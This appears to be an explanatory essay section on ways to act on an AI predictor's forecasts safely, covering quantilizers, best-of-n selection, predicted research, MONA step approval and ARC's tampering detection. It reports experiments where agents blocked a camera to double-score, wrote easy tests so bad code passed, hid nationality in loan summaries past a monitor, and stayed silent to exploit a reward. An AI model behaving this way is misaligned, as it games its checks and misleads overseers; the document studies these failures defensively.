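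Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent. The July paper does not include that result and leaves the safety of such agents to future work. LawZero lists such agents among its current research.

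## Safer ways to act on predictions

If a predictor reliably forecasts camera footage and gauge readings but nobody can trust its answers about latent facts, people can still use it by changing how they act on its forecasts. They can limit how hard they search for a good forecast, ask for research instead of plans, approve plans by their steps, or check why a forecast looks good.

### Picking at random from the better plans

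The owner of the SmartVault lost the diamond by always carrying out the plan with the best predicted footage. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less aggressive rule for choosing plans. A system that follows this rule is a quantilizer, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015). It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would be likely to propose, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

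*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

The protection follows from a short calculation, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a among ordinary plans, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. It never picks the rest. For every plan, therefore,

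Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that plan a does, where h(a) is never negative. The expected harm is

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary plan, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows which plans are harmful and the harmful ones get the highest scores.

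In the invented SmartVault example, one plan in 100 protects the diamond with a probability of 0.95, and one in 100,000 tampers with the camera and scores higher. If the owner treats these as the ordinary plans, the results are:

| Fraction q | Chance of choosing a tampering plan | Chance that the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (any plan) | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95% |
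| 0.1% | 1% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.001% | 100% | 0% |

With q at 1 per cent, the owner keeps nearly all the benefit of selection, and tampering is exactly 100 times as likely as with a random plan. An owner who picked the best of 100,000 plans kept the diamond only 35 per cent of the time.

The owner can choose q well only because the example specifies how common each kind of plan is. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

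### When the bound is too weak

A hard task needs a small q, which loosens the bound on harm. If only one ordinary plan in a million protected the diamond, the owner would have to select from about the top millionth of plans to have a good chance of finding it, and the bound would allow up to a million times the ordinary harm. In the example, tampering plans would fill that top millionth. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks that people sometimes do well already.

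The risk accumulates with repeated use. At q = 1 per cent, each decision has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a plan that involves tampering, so the chance of at least one such plan over 1,000 decisions is 63 per cent. The risk is much greater if a system applies the rule separately to each step of a plan. With q = 0.1, ten steps can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as it would ordinarily be. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

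The bound also covers harms but not lost benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary flood plans do damage that the score leaves out, and the other half bring an equal benefit that is also left out. Ordinary plans then do no net harm on average, yet the best-scoring ones might all come from the damaging half. Carey proves that if such hidden benefits and harms have no limit, the only rule with any guarantee is imitation, picking an ordinary plan without regard to its score.

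Developers might instead subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual plans and choose the plan with the highest result. *When to use quantilization* points out that this rule tends to settle on a single plan, and nothing limits the hidden harm in that plan. Choosing randomly among several plans spreads this risk.

Finally, developers need a source for the distribution of ordinary plans. If they train a model to predict what engineers would propose, the bound compares the quantilizer with the model, not with the engineers. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this difficulty in a related method, which limits how far an AI system may depart from a model of trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a model that accounts for its uncertainty gives a small probability to people doing something odd, especially if the odd behaviour is simple.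 A system trained to get high reward can exploit that probability.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by training a system built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. The system could depart from the original model by no more than 10 nats, a unit of information. It learned to stay silent much of the time, because the student often responded to silence with silence, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. A limit of 10 nats roughly permits behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers are silent in this way even that often. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 would stay within the same limit, so it could make the same mistake.

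One proposed remedy is a model that considers several plausible accounts of what people would do, gives each action the lowest probability that any account assigns it, and puts the remaining probability on requesting help. Such a model would restore the guarantee in theory, but nobody has found a practical way to build one.

### Experiments with limited selection

Carey compared quantilizers with full optimisation and with imitation in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward, so the optimiser leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than optimisers on the true goal in all three tasks, but only one, which learned from the top 1 per cent of the robot demonstrations, clearly beat imitation. In the other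 two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

Language model developers often use best-of-n, a method similar to quantilizing in which a model writes n answers and a learned grader picks the one it scores highest. This makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as if the model had answered only once, so n corresponds to 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises at first, it may keep rising or peak and then fall.

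They also developed a way to find the peak. In one test, the grader was accurate except on its top-scoring 5 per cent of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Choosing less greedily improved true quality by about 10 per cent once n reached roughly 50. But to find the right setting, developers need a sample of answers with true ratings. The vault's owner could get one by trying plans on vaults that hold cheap stones and having a jeweller inspect each stone afterwards. However, a few hundred trials would probably not include a plan that occurs once in 100,000, so the owner would see no sign that searching further was dangerous.

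*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a different remedy, marking down candidates whose quality is uncertain. The paper also gives some idea of what people lose by searching less. If true quality follows a normal distribution, the answer a perfect grader picks from N candidates will average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises this ceiling only from 3.0 to 4.3. People lose little by searching less in such cases, but they lose more when most plans fail outright and only a rare one works.

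### Predicting what careful researchers would write

Hubinger and colleagues propose using the predictor to forecast research instead of the results of plans. The user supplies one observation, such as a careful engineer starting a project on flood barriers, and asks for a prediction of a later one, such as the finished report a year on. To predict the report well, the predictor has to model roughly what the engineer would do during that year.

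This procedure avoids direct planning because nobody ranks actions by their predicted results. The predictor returns a report that the engineer would probably write, rather than the one that would most impress its readers. The report may still recommend a plan, but one that an engineer trying to protect the town would plausibly arrive at and could explain.

Generating a single predicted report and using it amounts to applying a quantilizer with q = 1 to reports. If the predictions are accurate, the predicted report is no more likely to contain a disastrous mistake than a real one. This protection weakens if the user generates 1,000 reports and keeps the most convincing one, because that is best-of-n selection with n = 1,000.

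Hubinger and colleagues think the approach could reach human-level and slightly superhuman performance on individual tasks. Much of the gain would come from predicting long chains of research, in which each predicted researcher builds on the last one's work. Every predicted researcher in the chain would then have to be trustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect repeated simulation to yield more than slightly superhuman ability, however many researchers the system predicts or however long they work. *when to use quantilization* is more pessimistic about imitating human reasoning in general, expecting it to make thinking faster but not better. Users would therefore miss out on ideas that no person would have reached, including some of the most valuable ones.

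The approach also depends on people having written the text. Users can make an AI author less likely by asking for something less remarkable than the brilliant flood-control report in the earlier example. If reports by people and by AI systems are equally likely to be merely competent, the chance that an AI system wrote such a report equals the AI share of all reports, which was 1 per cent in that example. But if AI systems come to write 60 per cent of reports, the chance rises to 60 per cent, even for a merely competent report. Most of those systems may be harmless, but the user would no longer be relying on human judgement.

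A user could ask the predictor for a report dated 2015, before language models could write one. This works for old questions, but a 2015 report describing cracks in a dam completed in 2025 is so unlikely that the predictor might infer that somebody forged the date. Attaching web addresses to training data would help users specify a trustworthy source, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that an address is only another observation that someone could have faked.

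### Approving steps instead of results

The vault's owner could refuse any plan that nobody understands. Researchers at Google DeepMind based a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") on a similar idea. Their experiments concern AI agents, but they are relevant to the owner's choice because they compare selecting by results with selecting by whether each step makes sense to a person.

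Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

reward now + rewards from all later steps.

MONA leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion of the action:

reward now + approval of this step.

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve a step that should help later. But the agent gains nothing from a step that only improves the eventual score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in three tasks, with the same rewards and approvals available to both.

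One task closely resembled the SmartVault. An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent earned a point for each box, so it could score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The agent trained on total reward learned to do this, whereas the agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box as intended. Tampering became more common as Farquhar and colleagues let agents take more future steps into account.

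In another task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Training on the total reward taught it to write correct but easy tests that bad programs could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of tests. Training with MONA produced a lower measured score but better programs.

In the third task, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. Under MONA, changing the applicant's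 nationality made little difference to the decisions.

These tasks are small and designed to reward cheating, and the two that use language models have only two steps. They show that approving steps can prevent tampering that the overseer would not have noticed, but they don't show how well the method works on long, realistic projects.

The approval must not depend on results. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, and the hidden signals came back. The researchers warn that asking a more powerful predictor for approval could have a similar effect. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and predict that the loan will score well without mentioning why. An owner who asked the oracle whether each command would lead to good footage would again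 be choosing plans by footage.

Step-by-step approval also fails when a single step can cause the harm. In the programming task, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Overseers have to keep steps small enough to judge, and even then an AI system may gain by persuading them that a bad step is good.

The drawback of MONA is that it loses good plans that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts thought it was a blunder until they saw how well it worked, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, the researchers do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and fixing bad behaviour is usually enough.

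*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows when rewarding individual steps doesn't worsen the outcome. Every action that earns the highest total step reward must also lead to the best outcome. If even one worse action ties for the highest total, a system can earn the maximum reward and still get a worse result. An overseer who looks only at the latest step is especially likely to cause such a tie, by missing earlier evidence that changes the step's value. For the vault, reviewers therefore need to follow the whole plan so far, which takes more work than watching the predicted footage.

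### Asking why the reading looks good

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which introduced the SmartVault, later looked for a way to detect tampering by distinguishing between possible causes of good footage. A camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If someone has put a picture in front of the lens, the camera shows a diamond because somebody designed the picture to look like one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests that these two causes should correspond to different computations inside the predictor. Developers could then reject a plan if an unusual computation led to the prediction of good footage.

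This could also help with the flood plan that sent water through the streets. The gauge at the bridge normally reads low because the river is low, but under that plan it reads low because the water has gone elsewhere. A detector would only have to recognise that this low reading has a different cause from the low readings in training, without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

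This may be impossible in some cases, and ARC illustrates why with a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a at random and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes. For example, 5 passes with a = 2 because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. Most other numbers fail. With a = 2, 6 fails because 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. It is a Carmichael number. These are rare and pass for a different reason than primes do.

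Suppose people know only this test and have a computer search for a large prime with some extra property. If primes rarely have the property and other numbers often do, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, if protecting the diamond is difficult and tampering is easy, a search for a plan that produces good footage may return one that involves tampering.

Mathematicians can now distinguish primes from composite numbers, such as 561, that pass the simpler test. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. Stronger tests of this kind came in the 1970s, long after the simpler test was known. ARC worries that training could similarly produce a predictor that forecasts good footage in both cases, with no efficient way to tell which case it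 is in.

In a sense, a predictor like that would not contain the answer to whether the diamond was there, so no reward for honesty could train a reporter to give it. Examining the predictor's internals would not help either, because no efficient procedure could read off the answer.

The post's author knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart. He still doubted that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, partly because this would be a striking claim about every possible computation. He guessed there was about a 20 per cent chance that some version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

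Even a working detector might reject a new way of protecting the diamond, because the new method could produce good footage by an unfamiliar route that the detector could not distinguish from tampering. The owner could set the detector to accept more unfamiliar routes, but it would then let more tampering through.

If the mechanisms are indistinguishable, ARC suggests making the sensors so hard to fool that no plan would do it by accident. Any plan that fooled them would then have to come from a process that was in some sense trying to tamper. Developers could look for signs of this in whatever proposed the plan, even if the predictor could not distinguish tampering from real success. ARC considers finding these signs the harder step, since a program might learn to propose successful plans without distinguishing why they succeed.
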